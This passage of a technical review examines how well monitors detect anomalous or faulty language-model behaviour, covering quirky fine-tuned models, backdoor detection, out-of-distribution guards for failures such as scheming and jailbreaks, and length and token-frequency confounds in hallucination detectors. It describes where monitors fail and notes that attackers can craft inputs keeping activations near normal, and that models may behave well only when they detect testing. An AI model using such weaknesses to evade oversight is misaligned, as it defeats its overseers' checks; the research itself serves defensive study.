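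Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, removed this shortcut. They used 16 names for characters who answer like Alice and 16 for characters who answer like Bob. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names. The test prompts used the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like ones, so every test name was new to the detector. On Mistral 7B, the Mahalanobis distance on activations then did the same or worse on every dataset except modular addition, and much worse on many. EleutherAI also found a significant drop with the original probe-based detector, even though a good probe for the answer should not depend on who is being asked.

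### Results differ between models and tasks

The table gives average AUROCs with the varied names. Johnston and colleagues tested the sparse-feature count only on Llama.

| Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Newly active sparse features | – | 0.74 |
| Quantum entropy (uses test data) | 0.94 | 0.79 |

These averages combine strong results on arithmetic with much weaker results on other tasks. The AUROC on the five arithmetic tasks, averaged over a range of detectors, was 0.90 for Mistral and 0.92 for Llama. On the other five tasks, which included judging the sentiment of reviews and answering science questions, it was 0.69 for Mistral and 0.50 for Llama, which is no better than chance.

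Detection failed on Llama partly because, on three of the five tasks, the model had not properly learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was no unusual behaviour to detect. It had learned to do so on the questions about population and sentiment, but the average AUROCs there were still only 0.49 and 0.53. EleutherAI concluded in *MAD research update 2* that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

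Conversely, the detectors averaged 0.88 on modular addition questions even though Mistral's answers hardly depended on the character. They were separating two groups of names that the model had learned to tell apart. An operator would have received frequent alarms despite little change in the model's answers.

Whether detection succeeded depended largely on how far apart the two kinds of prompt were in the activations. Johnston and colleagues measured this at each layer as

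$$S = \frac{\|\mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}}\|^2}{\text{total variance}}$$

where the numerator is the squared distance between the two average activations. No detector did well when *S* was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Like the strength of a property in the previous section, *S* can't be measured without examples of the behaviour in question. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that an operator could compute without them. The variance of the model's outputs was the best candidate, but it explained only about a fifth of the differences in *S*.

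If a detector fails, switching to another activation score is unlikely to help. Across datasets and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the sparse-feature count. The scores clearly succeed and fail on the same tasks, though these correlations don't prove that they flag the same individual cases, because AUROC measures overall performance. An operator who runs all three and finds that they agree learns little more than from running one.

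Scores based on attribution were more independent. Attribution estimates how much the model's answer would change if part of its computation were replaced, for example by its average value. The correlation between the Mahalanobis distance on activations and the local outlier factor on attributions was 0.60. Detectors usually did somewhat worse on attributions than on activations, but on Mistral's natural-language inference task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the local outlier factor scored 0.96 on attributions and 0.51 on activations. Simply combining the two kinds of data did not improve the average score, so an operator would need to know which to trust for a given task.

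### When the trusted set has different answers or easier questions

The science questions in the SciQ dataset show how a trusted set can mislead a detector. Each prompt gives a question and a proposed answer, and the model has to judge whether the answer is right. The proposed answer was right for more than 99% of the easy questions in the trusted set but wrong for more than 99% of the hard questions in the test set. Johnston and colleagues had not intended this difference, but they kept the dataset to see how the detectors would perform.

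The detectors performed poorly on SciQ. They averaged an AUROC of 0.52 on Mistral, and at one layer the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.38, so it tended to rank normal cases as more anomalous than quirky ones. A likely reason is that a model answering correctly in the test set says "no" almost every time, which is unlike anything in the trusted set. Bob says "yes" whenever the proposed answer appears in the accompanying passage, and so sometimes resembles the trusted examples more closely.

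In an extreme case, the score depends only on the answer and is high for "no" and low for "yes". Alice answers "no" to all 100 test questions, while Bob answers "no" to 60 and "yes" to 40. Bob's answers never score higher than Alice's, and they tie with hers 60% of the time, so the AUROC is half of 0.6, or 0.30. The detector ranks Bob's mistaken "yes" answers as the most normal in the test.

Such a shift doesn't always make the detectors fail. The answers to the population questions shifted just as much, from all "yes" to all "no" among Alice's cases, and the detectors still averaged 0.91 on Mistral. Bob's cases must have differed from Alice's on these questions in ways that outweighed the change of answer.

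Differences in difficulty can cause false alarms that AUROC doesn't reveal. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations for the population questions, the second principal component at a middle layer separated easy questions from hard ones, even when the model was answering normally. AUROC compares hard questions with other hard questions, so if difficulty adds the same amount to every test score, the ranking stays the same. But an alarm set at the 95th percentile of the easy trusted cases could go off for nearly every hard question. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold may be difficult for this reason.

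### Detecting a mode is not detecting a wrong answer

Bob's rule sometimes gives the correct answer, so it is possible to check what the detectors respond to. Johnston and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for questions where Alice and Bob agree and questions where they disagree. When they agree, the quirky answer is as correct as the normal one, so a detector of wrong answers should not distinguish them.

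On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83 when the characters agreed and 0.79 when they disagreed. On Llama, the figures were 0.75 and 0.71. Quantum entropy on Mistral scored 0.93 when they agreed and 0.96 when they disagreed. The detectors were therefore picking up Bob's way of answering, or just the presence of a Bob-like name, rather than mistakes.

A perfect detector of Bob's mode can still be a mediocre detector of errors. If Alice and Bob answer the same number of questions, and Alice gets 10% wrong and Bob 40%, the detector's AUROC is 1 for telling the characters apart but only 0.70 for detecting errors, the same as for the answer-length signal described earlier. That would disappoint someone who runs a question-answering service and wants to know which replies are false.

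For other purposes, an operator wants a mode detector. In the vault example, the alarm should go off when the model predicts camera tampering, even though it predicts the picture accurately. A model also deserves attention if it has switched to an unreliable shortcut that hasn't yet given a wrong answer, or if it behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested. Johnston and colleagues suggest using detectors to find suspicious training examples, which developers could then investigate or discard. For these uses, Bob's flagged cases with correct answers are not false alarms.

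But the agreement test can't distinguish a mode of reasoning from the context that triggers it. Fine-tuning taught the models to separate two groups of names, and activations can reflect that distinction whether or not the model then reasons differently, as Mistral's activations did in modular addition. A detector that only recognises the trigger would miss the same faulty reasoning when it had a different trigger or none.

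### Novelty, distribution and error

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that distance in a model's activations can't reliably show even whether an input is of a new kind. Their evidence comes mainly from image classifiers. In one experiment, they trained a small network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could pick out dogs. The AUROC was 0.54. The network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so it gave both much the same activations, and no distance computed from activations can reveal a difference they don't contain.

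When activity on new inputs does differ from trusted activity, the many irrelevant directions can hide the difference. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average across four larger image networks. But they needed examples of the new images to choose those directions, and the best choice for one set of new images made detection worse on others.

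They also give a theoretical argument, based on Bayes' rule. The odds that a case *x* comes from a new source instead of the trusted one are

$$\frac{P(\text{new} \mid x)}{P(\text{trusted} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{new})}{p(x \mid \text{trusted})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{new})}{P(\text{trusted})}$$

The trusted set tells us about only one of these terms, $p(x \mid \text{trusted})$. Suppose trusted cases are centred on 0 and new ones on 2, both with a spread of 1. Cases at 2 and −2 are equally far from the trusted average, so they have the same Mahalanobis distance. But the first fraction on the right is about 7.4 at 2 and about 0.0025 at −2. The case at −2 is far more likely to be an unusual trusted case than a new one, but the detector can't distinguish it from the case at 2 without information about where new cases tend to lie.

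A better description of the trusted data doesn't solve the problem. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance of an image network's activations with equal spread in all directions, the fit to the trusted data got worse but detection improved. Johnston and colleagues tried a normalising flow, a network that can describe much more complicated distributions than a single Gaussian. Scoring Llama's activations by their probability under the flow gave an average AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.74 for the plain Mahalanobis distance.

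This argument addresses only whether distance from trusted activity indicates novelty. A monitor for failures also needs novelty to indicate failure, but many novel cases are harmless, and a model can make a familiar mistake on a familiar question. Language models learn far more varied features than a network trained on three kinds of image, so fewer differences should be missing from their activations. That helps with the problem in the dogs and cats example, but not with choosing the relevant directions.

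### Novelty as a weak first filter

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that a monitor can use novelty to decide which cases deserve a closer look, without equating it with failure, alongside a classifier trained on known failures. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this combination in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that deliberately left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery, scheming and lying about the results of software tools.

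They then added a Mahalanobis score to the guard's own score:

$$S_{\text{combined}} = S_{\text{guard}} + \lambda\, D$$

The weight λ was the largest that did not make the monitor catch fewer unsafe conversations of known kinds. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, a guard based on Gemma 2 9B caught 38.8% of the new failures by itself and 44.8% with the Mahalanobis score. The share rose from 46% to 65% for jailbreaks but only from 0% to 1.8% for insecure code, and it stayed below 10% for the two kinds of deception about tools.

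The improvement depended heavily on which activations the detector used. The gain was 6 points with activations from the guard model's last token, but between 0.5 and 1.8 points with activations from the original Gemma model or with the guard's activations combined over all tokens. There is good reason to expect the guard's last token to work best, since the guard was trained to classify conversations there. But Feng and colleagues compared these options using examples of the new failures, which an operator waiting for an unforeseen failure would not have.

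Unfamiliar inputs also caused false alarms. The combined monitor flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations that had been translated into Swahili, while the guard alone flagged none. If a service had 10,000 harmless conversations a day, 500 of them in Swahili, the Swahili conversations would cause 492 false alarms and the other 9,500 would cause 95.

Adding only 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the trusted set reduced the false alarm rate on Swahili to 7.6%, or 38 a day in the example, without lowering the average detection of new failures. An operator could do the same for each new kind of harmless case that reviewers clear. But the experiment doesn't show whether the monitor would still catch failures that occur in Swahili. Every addition to the trusted set widens what counts as normal, and if reviewers mistakenly clear a subtle failure, the monitor will be less likely to flag it again.

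### Asking whether trusted examples explain the output

An attacker can also evade any detector that measures distance between activations, by crafting inputs that cause harmful behaviour while keeping the activations close to normal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) avoid activations and test whether the model's output on a new case depends on the same weights as its outputs on trusted cases. This test is closer to Christiano's original question.

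1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by adjusting its weights at random, while staying close to the original.
2. For each copy, measure the loss on every trusted example, which shows how badly the copy predicts the expected output.
3. For each copy, also measure the loss on the new case, using the original model's own output as the expected one.
4. Calculate how strongly the losses on the new case and on each trusted example rise and fall together across the copies, and average the correlations.

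A high average suggests that the new output relies on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted ones, and a low average raises an alarm. The method doesn't require knowing the right answer to the new case. The theory behind it is that a hidden behaviour must use weights that can change without harming normal performance, because ordinary testing would otherwise be likely to expose the behaviour.

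Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors, behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and activates with a trigger. On language models the AUROC was consistently at least 0.98, even for models trained to disguise the backdoor from detectors that read activations. The method needs more computation than a distance does, because each new case has to run through every altered copy, whereas a distance uses activations that the model has already computed. It is also unclear how well the method would work on failures that nobody planted. If a model takes a shortcut like Bob's, that shortcut may share much more machinery with normal answers than a backdoor does, which would leave less of a difference to detect.

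## When the signal follows output length

A hallucination detector may work mainly because false answers tend to be longer than true ones. Counting words would then work about as well, without reading any activations. Length can affect a signal when token scores are combined into one number, and also through the activations, which carry information about how long an output is or will be.

### Products, averages and maxima

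A model gives each token a probability, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$P = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which are all below 1, so longer answers tend to get lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 20-token answer has 0.12. An operator who treats low probability as a sign of error would flag the longer answer, although the tokens in both answers are equally probable. Semantic entropy, a popular error detector, can also depend on length. It samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how evenly the probability spreads over the groups.

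Averaging a signal over tokens removes the effect of length if the tokens are alike throughout the answer, but often they aren't. Suppose the first five tokens of an answer each have an entropy (a measure of the model's uncertainty) of 1, and later tokens, which only fill out the sentence, have 0.2. The average is 1 for a 5-token answer and 0.4 for a 20-token one, so the longer answer looks more certain. Short averages are also noisier. If tokens are independent, an average over 4 tokens has five times the standard deviation of an average over 100, so an alarm set at an extreme value will go off disproportionately often for short answers.

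Maxima rise with length, because every extra token is another chance of a high score. If 0.1% of harmless tokens score above the threshold, the chance of a false alarm on a harmless output of *T* independent tokens is

$$1 - 0.999^{T}$$

If a monitor flags an output when any token's signal crosses a threshold, and each token in a harmless output has an independent 0.1% chance of crossing it, the chance of a false alarm is 9.5% for 100 tokens and 63% for 1,000. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar signal values, so the real increase is slower, but a threshold tuned on short outputs will still cause more false alarms on long ones.

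In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) measured this difference on three reasoning models and four benchmarks. The highest token entropy in a model's reasoning and the average token entropy predicted wrong answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.677 and 0.673. When they compared only outputs of similar length, the AUROC fell by 0.050 for the maximum and 0.015 for the average, so more of the maximum's score came from length. But averaging can dilute a brief signal in a long text, as when the averaging probe for Gemini missed nearly all attacks in very long prompts.

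### Reading length from activations

A model's activations contain information about output length even before it generates the first token. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict the number of tokens in an answer from the activations at the end of the prompt. On ordinary questions, the probes' average error was 57% to 88% of the error from always guessing the median length. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the average error was 117 tokens with the probe and 204 with the median guess.

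Some of this information is visible in the question. On school mathematics problems, always guessing the median length gave an average error of 58.7 tokens for Llama, a predictor that used only the prompt's length and wording gave 50.5, and the probe gave 42.3. The prompt's length and wording therefore accounted for about half of the probe's improvement over the median guess. Merzouk and colleagues excluded answers that reached the 1,024-token limit, which removed about a third of Llama's answers to one set of long reasoning problems.

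The direction the probe found can also change how much the model writes. Llama's answers to the mathematics problems averaged 227 tokens, but when Merzouk and colleagues added or subtracted the direction at layer 24, the average ranged from 155 to 283. They did not test random directions for comparison, so some of this effect may not be specific to length.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, probed Qwen2.5-7B at the first and last tokens of its answers. The probes predicted the final length well from about layer 10 onwards at the first token, and from layer 2 onwards at the last. However, the study used only 100 prompts, taken from a benchmark whose prompts request a particular length, so the first-token result may partly reflect the requested length.

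These results suggest that it is hard to avoid information about length by changing which layer or token a monitor reads. Nearly every layer carries this information at the last token, which many monitors use, and reading from the start of the answer instead doesn't reliably remove it. However, a probe can recover a property that accounts for very little of the variation in the activations. The studies therefore show that a label-free search could pick up length, but not how often length would be prominent enough for the search to select it.

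### EigenScore and effective rank

Two scores based on the spread of activations show how closely a detector can follow output length. EigenScore uses several answers to the same question, with one activation for each. The eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix measure how much the activations vary along perpendicular directions, and the score is higher when the activations are more spread out. The idea is that a model that has learned the answer will give much the same one each time.

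If the model answers "Paris" ten times, the activations are identical, but if it writes ten different sentences that all name Paris, the activations spread out even though the answer is the same. Longer answers leave more room for differences in wording, which plausibly explains why EigenScore rises with length.

The calculation for effective rank is almost the same as for RankMe, the criterion for choosing a layer, but it uses eigenvalues computed from the tokens of one answer instead of a collection of answers. An answer with *T* tokens gives at most *T* non-zero eigenvalues, so its effective rank can't exceed *T*, whether the answer is true or false.

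Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, compared such detectors with simple measures of length. They used three sets of factual questions, NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, and sampled ten answers to each question. They then sampled one more answer at a low temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random, and GPT-4o-mini graded that answer against a reference. The AUROCs in the table are averages over the three sets, with five example answers in each prompt.

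| Score | Correlation with length, Llama 3.1 8B | Correlation with length, Mistral 7B | AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.84 | −0.42 | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Length of one answer | – | – | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of the ten answers | – | – | 0.721 | 0.713 |
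| Standard deviation of the ten lengths | – | – | 0.751 | 0.610 |

On Mistral, mean length was a better detector than EigenScore, so an operator choosing between the two could have counted tokens and ignored the activations. On Llama, EigenScore beat mean length by less than 0.03, and the standard deviation of the lengths did slightly better than either. Semantic entropy beat every length measure on both models.

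EigenScore may measure something besides length. Their correlation of 0.83 means that length accounts for about 68% of the variance in EigenScore, and the rest could help separate true answers from false ones. Testing this requires comparing answers of similar length.

Perplexity is based on the average improbability of a model's output tokens under that model, but it can still depend on length despite the averaging. It rose steeply with length on Llama and fell with length on Mistral, so a correction developed on one model could make the length effect worse on another. Choosing each score's direction is also a problem without labels. Every AUROC in the study is at least 0.5, even for scores with almost no predictive power, which suggests that Janiak and colleagues used the labels to choose the directions.

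### ROUGE labels penalise long answers

Many earlier studies graded answers with ROUGE-L instead of a model judge. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, allowing gaps. Precision is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the answer, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. The usual score, F1, combines them:

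$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In one of Janiak and colleagues' examples, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". The model replies with a correct 12-word sentence that ends with "1813". Recall is 1 but precision is 1/12, so F1 is 0.15. This is below their threshold of 0.3, so the correct answer counts as a hallucination. For any one-word reference, a correct answer of *n* words has an F1 of at most 2/(*n* + 1), which is below the threshold when the answer has six or more words.

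Janiak and colleagues tested this fault by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers and grading them with ROUGE. On NQ-Open, the AUROC rose from 0.852 with no repetition to 0.964 with four repetitions. On SQuAD it rose from 0.842 to 0.948, and on TriviaQA from 0.843 to 0.919. Repeating a true sentence doesn't make it false, so the apparent improvement came from the labels. The experiment didn't test whether long answers are more likely to be wrong, which would require reliable grades.

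The length baseline's performance depended heavily on the grader. With no example answers in the prompt, the length of a single Mistral answer had an average AUROC of 0.908 against ROUGE labels and 0.644 against the model judge. EigenScore fell from 0.817 to 0.656 with the same change of grader. Someone who used ROUGE to choose between detectors could have picked one largely because its scores tracked answer length.

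### When the detector and the grader share a bias

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when grading errors merely blur a comparison and when they distort it. Let *A* be a detector's true AUROC. Among answers that the grader marks correct, let *a* be the share that really are correct. Among those it marks wrong, let *b* be the share that really are wrong. If the grader's errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, their formula for the measured AUROC simplifies to

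$$A_{\text{measured}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (a + b - 1)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With *a* and *b* both at 0.9, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.74, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 has a measured AUROC of 0.66. Both measured values are closer to chance, but on average the detectors keep their order as long as *a* + *b* is greater than 1.

The formula no longer holds if the detector and the grader both depend on length. Suppose a test has 100 true and 100 false answers, and half of each group are long. Length then has a true AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. Now suppose the grader marks every long true answer as false, as ROUGE might. It accepts only the 50 short true answers and rejects the other 150, of which 100 are long. The measured AUROC of length rises to 0.83. A useful detector that ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.70 would have a measured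 AUROC of only 0.63, well below that of length.

More data won't correct this error, which Santilli and colleagues call mutual bias, because it has a consistent direction. A detector's AUROC is too high if it gives high uncertainty to answers that the grader wrongly rejects, and too low if it gives them low uncertainty. The same argument applies to any other property that affects both the detector and the grader.

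They tested for mutual bias in practice using eight detectors, seven graders, four sets of questions and four models. To check the graders, they collected four human ratings for each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-72B, prompted to judge each answer, and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check factual consistency, agreed best with the human ratings. Many of the usual graders based on shared words or similar text representations agreed poorly.

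Several detectors' scores also rose or fell with length. Changing the grader changed how the detectors ranked, especially sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes. Token and character counts were competitive under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last under the model-based graders.

Model judges are a better choice than ROUGE, but they may still have a length bias. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a model judge's errors correlated with text length (0.17). Santilli and colleagues point out that using the same model as judge and as part of the detector creates another risk of shared errors.

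### Why the two studies rank length differently

Both studies found that ROUGE flatters length, but they disagree about how well length does under a model judge. Janiak and colleagues found it competitive with sophisticated detectors, whereas Santilli and colleagues ranked it last. Their experiments differ in several ways:

| | Janiak and colleagues | Santilli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer as briefly as possible | Answer in one brief but complete sentence |
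| Models | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 | Falcon 7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral 7B v0.1 and v0.3 |
| Questions | NQ-Open, TriviaQA, SQuAD without its passages | The same three sets, with passages for SQuAD, plus SimpleQA |
| Length measure | Length of one answer, and the mean and standard deviation over ten | Tokens or characters in one answer |
| Model-based grader | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-72B and AlignScore |

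The instruction is the most likely cause. When a model is asked to answer as briefly as possible, some answers are a single name and others continue into explanations, so length can reflect hesitation or a failure to stop. When it is asked for a complete sentence, even a confident answer is several words long, and the remaining differences in length may depend more on the phrasing or the length of the name. Cutting the output after the first sentence should also weaken length as a signal, because it removes text that follows the answer.

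The performance of length as a signal also depends on how it is measured. Averaging over ten answers raised the AUROC of length on Llama from 0.671 to 0.721. The standard deviation of the lengths partly measures whether the model gives the same answer each time, so it resembles detectors such as semantic entropy. Santilli and colleagues used the length of one answer, which can't show whether answers are consistent.

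With one answer per question, the results for Llama hardly conflict with the second study. Length scored 0.671, well below perplexity at 0.784 and semantic entropy at 0.773. The results for Mistral do conflict with it, since length scored 0.693 and perplexity only 0.635. Both studies used Mistral 7B v0.3, but Santilli and colleagues averaged their rankings over models and datasets, so an exception might not show. Running both instructions on this model with the same judge would be a direct test.

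Refusals may also have made length a better predictor of hallucination in the first study. Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal like "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than an answer like "Paris". With example answers in the prompt, refusals made up more than a quarter of the Llama responses counted as hallucinations on NQ-Open and SQuAD. But refusals can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral refused only 11 of 3,842 TriviaQA questions, and the length of a single answer still had an AUROC of 0.729 there.

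### When longer answers really are worse

Errors can make an output longer. Janiak and colleagues suggest that a model adds detail to make a false answer coherent, and that one mistake leads to others. Difficult problems also take longer to work through, and models get more of them wrong. A long report also contains more claims that could be false. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false and the chances are independent, a text with 5 claims has a 23% chance of at least one error, and a text with 20 claims has a 64% chance.

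*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) provides good evidence that the link between output length and errors doesn't always come from faulty grading. The study covered eight model configurations and five benchmarks, and graded final answers by exact match, so extra words could not lower the score of a correct answer. Length predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, where longer outputs were more likely to be wrong, and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions.

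Althoubi attributes the difference to the answer format, because length varies more with difficulty in open-ended mathematics. Length was a useful signal even in models not trained to reason. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, its average AUROC was 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without it.

In the same study, the number of hedges such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's output on MATH-500 predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.807. After Althoubi removed the part of this count that output length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly below chance. The count had predicted errors only because longer outputs contained more hedges.

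Not every detector depends on length this much. In the experiments by Braun and colleagues, length alone had an AUROC of 0.686, which fell to 0.524 among outputs of similar length. Semantic entropy started at 0.678 and fell by only 0.018. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) likewise found no recurring dependence on length in the detectors it tested, even though length was strongly linked to error. One model's hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of its responses to 85% in the longest.

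The link between length and hallucination may not hold when the task changes, even if the subject stays the same. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested models that interpret chest X-rays. Across all requests, length predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.782. For targeted questions with short answers, the AUROC fell to 0.449, so longer answers were slightly less likely to contain a hallucination. An operator who tuned a length-based alarm on full reports could not rely on it for these questions.

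The link between output length and accuracy can also be much weaker in another model. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, had a peak accuracy on MATH-500 of 93%, for outputs of moderate length, but was only 44% accurate on the longest tenth. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was still 84% accurate on its longest tenth, a few points below its peak.

Althoubi found that length had a lower AUROC on the four other benchmarks than on MATH-500 in all eight configurations, by 0.079 to 0.220. In six of them, the AUROC of length dropped more than that of any other signal tested.

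## When the signal follows token frequency or wording

Two answers of the same length can still differ in how common their words are. Representing this difference is useful for a language model because a few tokens make up a large part of any text. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, tested eight models on Wikipedia passages in which "the" or "a" was the correct next token 7.5% of the time. Guessing a common word is therefore a sensible fallback, and activations carry information about frequency that a search without labels could pick up.

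### Frequency in embeddings and neurons

A model first turns each token into a vector called its embedding. In 20 models with 10 million to 70 billion parameters, a linear regression on the embeddings predicted the logarithm of a token's frequency, typically with a correlation of about 0.9. Most of the frequencies came from OpenWebText, a public collection of English web pages, because few developers publish their training data. The correlation was weakest for CodeGemma, a family of programming models whose training data probably resemble web pages least. It was highest for tiny models trained only on Shakespeare, where exact counts were available. The direction found by the regression therefore seems to reflect how often a token appeared in training.

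This direction may still have little influence on what the model does. Moving GPT-2 Small's final activation along it changed the next word from "Paris" to the rarer "Cologne" or the more common "London", but only when the shift was much larger than other directions typically need. As with output length, the correlations don't show that a search for the largest variance would select frequency.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that adjust a model's predictions according to token frequency. They worked mainly with Pythia 410M, a small model with public training data. If $f_i$ is the share of token *i* in that data, the frequency direction in the model's output scores is

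$$v_i = \log f_i - \text{mean}_j(\log f_j)$$

They tested each neuron in the last layer in three steps:

1. Replace the neuron's activation with its average and measure how much the model's loss changes.
2. Repeat this, but restore the part of the output scores that lies along *v*.
3. Compare the two changes. If the second is much smaller, the neuron works mainly through token frequency.

With *l* for the original scores and *l*′ for the scores after the replacement, the correction in the second step is

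$$\tilde{l} = l' + \frac{(l - l')\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

Several neurons passed this test, and the researchers found similar ones in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B. When Pythia is uncertain, its predictions move closer to overall token frequencies. One neuron moves predictions toward these frequencies and lowers the model's confidence by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This works because Pythia, on average, predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

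The training algorithm may contribute to this excess. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) simulates a model that has to learn only the frequencies of 5,000 tokens. Although the model started with the correct probabilities, Adam, a widely used training algorithm, pushed those of sufficiently rare tokens too low. Plain gradient descent kept them within about 4% of the correct values on average.

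An operator looking for neurons that vary with a model's confidence could well choose a token-frequency neuron. The operator would then find it hard to tell whether an alarm reflected doubt about the answer or just the kind of word expected next. This failure is plausible, but Stolfo and colleagues did not test the neurons as monitors.

### Outlier dimensions

Some coordinates of an activation, called outlier dimensions, have extreme values on most inputs. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) studied two of them in BERT-base, an early model that fills in missing words. Disabling both meant setting only 48 of the model's 110 million parameters to zero, but it lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Disabling two random coordinates had no effect.

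The size of both coordinates correlated with the frequency of the token being read, mostly in the middle layers for one and mostly in the early layers for the other. Puccetti and colleagues found no outlier dimensions in a protein model and an audio model, whose vocabularies have only 30 to 40 tokens. This fits the idea that the skewed token frequencies of a large vocabulary produce outlier dimensions.

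Macocco and colleagues studied the last layer of eight newer models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and looked at the token being predicted instead of the one being read. In five of the models, the outlier dimensions favoured common tokens. Pythia 12B had 36 such dimensions out of 5,120. Setting them to zero lowered the model's accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. With only those 36 dimensions kept, it predicted 195 different tokens, most often "the".

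BERT did the opposite, predicting more common words once its outliers were removed. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in the type of model and in how they defined an outlier may explain this. So an operator can't assume that a large coordinate has the same role in every model.

A large coordinate also does not necessarily distort a monitor. In Pythia 12B, the outliers push toward "the" about equally strongly whether the model predicts "the" or "States". When it predicts "States", the other coordinates outweigh them. A constant push adds nothing to the variance. Most last-layer outliers are not outliers in earlier layers, so a monitor that reads a middle layer avoids those.

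### How a few coordinates can dominate distance

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributes to the similarity between activations. They used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

In the last layer of XLNet, a 2019 language model, one coordinate has an average value of 180. The other 767 average close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.77. The large coordinate therefore contributes about 180² = 32,400 to an activation's squared length, while the others together contribute about 767 × 0.77² = 455. The activations of any two tokens look almost identical because both have a large value in that coordinate.

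The average alone doesn't prove that variances or Euclidean distances are distorted, because an offset of 180 in every activation would cancel out of both. Timkey and van Schijndel also checked whether the large coordinates drive the differences between pairs of tokens, by removing the most influential coordinate and recalculating the similarities. In XLNet's last layer, the new similarities explained only 3% of the variation in the old ones. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% after one coordinate was removed and 23% after three were removed. Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions with Euclidean distance.

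A single coordinate could dominate a search for the largest variance. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 20, the other 4,095 have standard deviations of 0.3, and all vary independently. The one coordinate has a variance of 400, more than the 369 of all the others combined, and the top principal component is that coordinate.

The dominant coordinates in these models correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation, and they affected the similarities much more than the models' predictions. A label-free method that uses raw activations could therefore sort answers by whether they end with a full stop. Macocco and colleagues describe a related effect in the middle layers of newer models, where particular tokens such as punctuation marks can produce values 1,000 times the mean. If some answers end with such a token and a length limit cuts others off mid-sentence,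 this difference could outweigh all other differences between their activations. Neither study tested these effects on a monitor.

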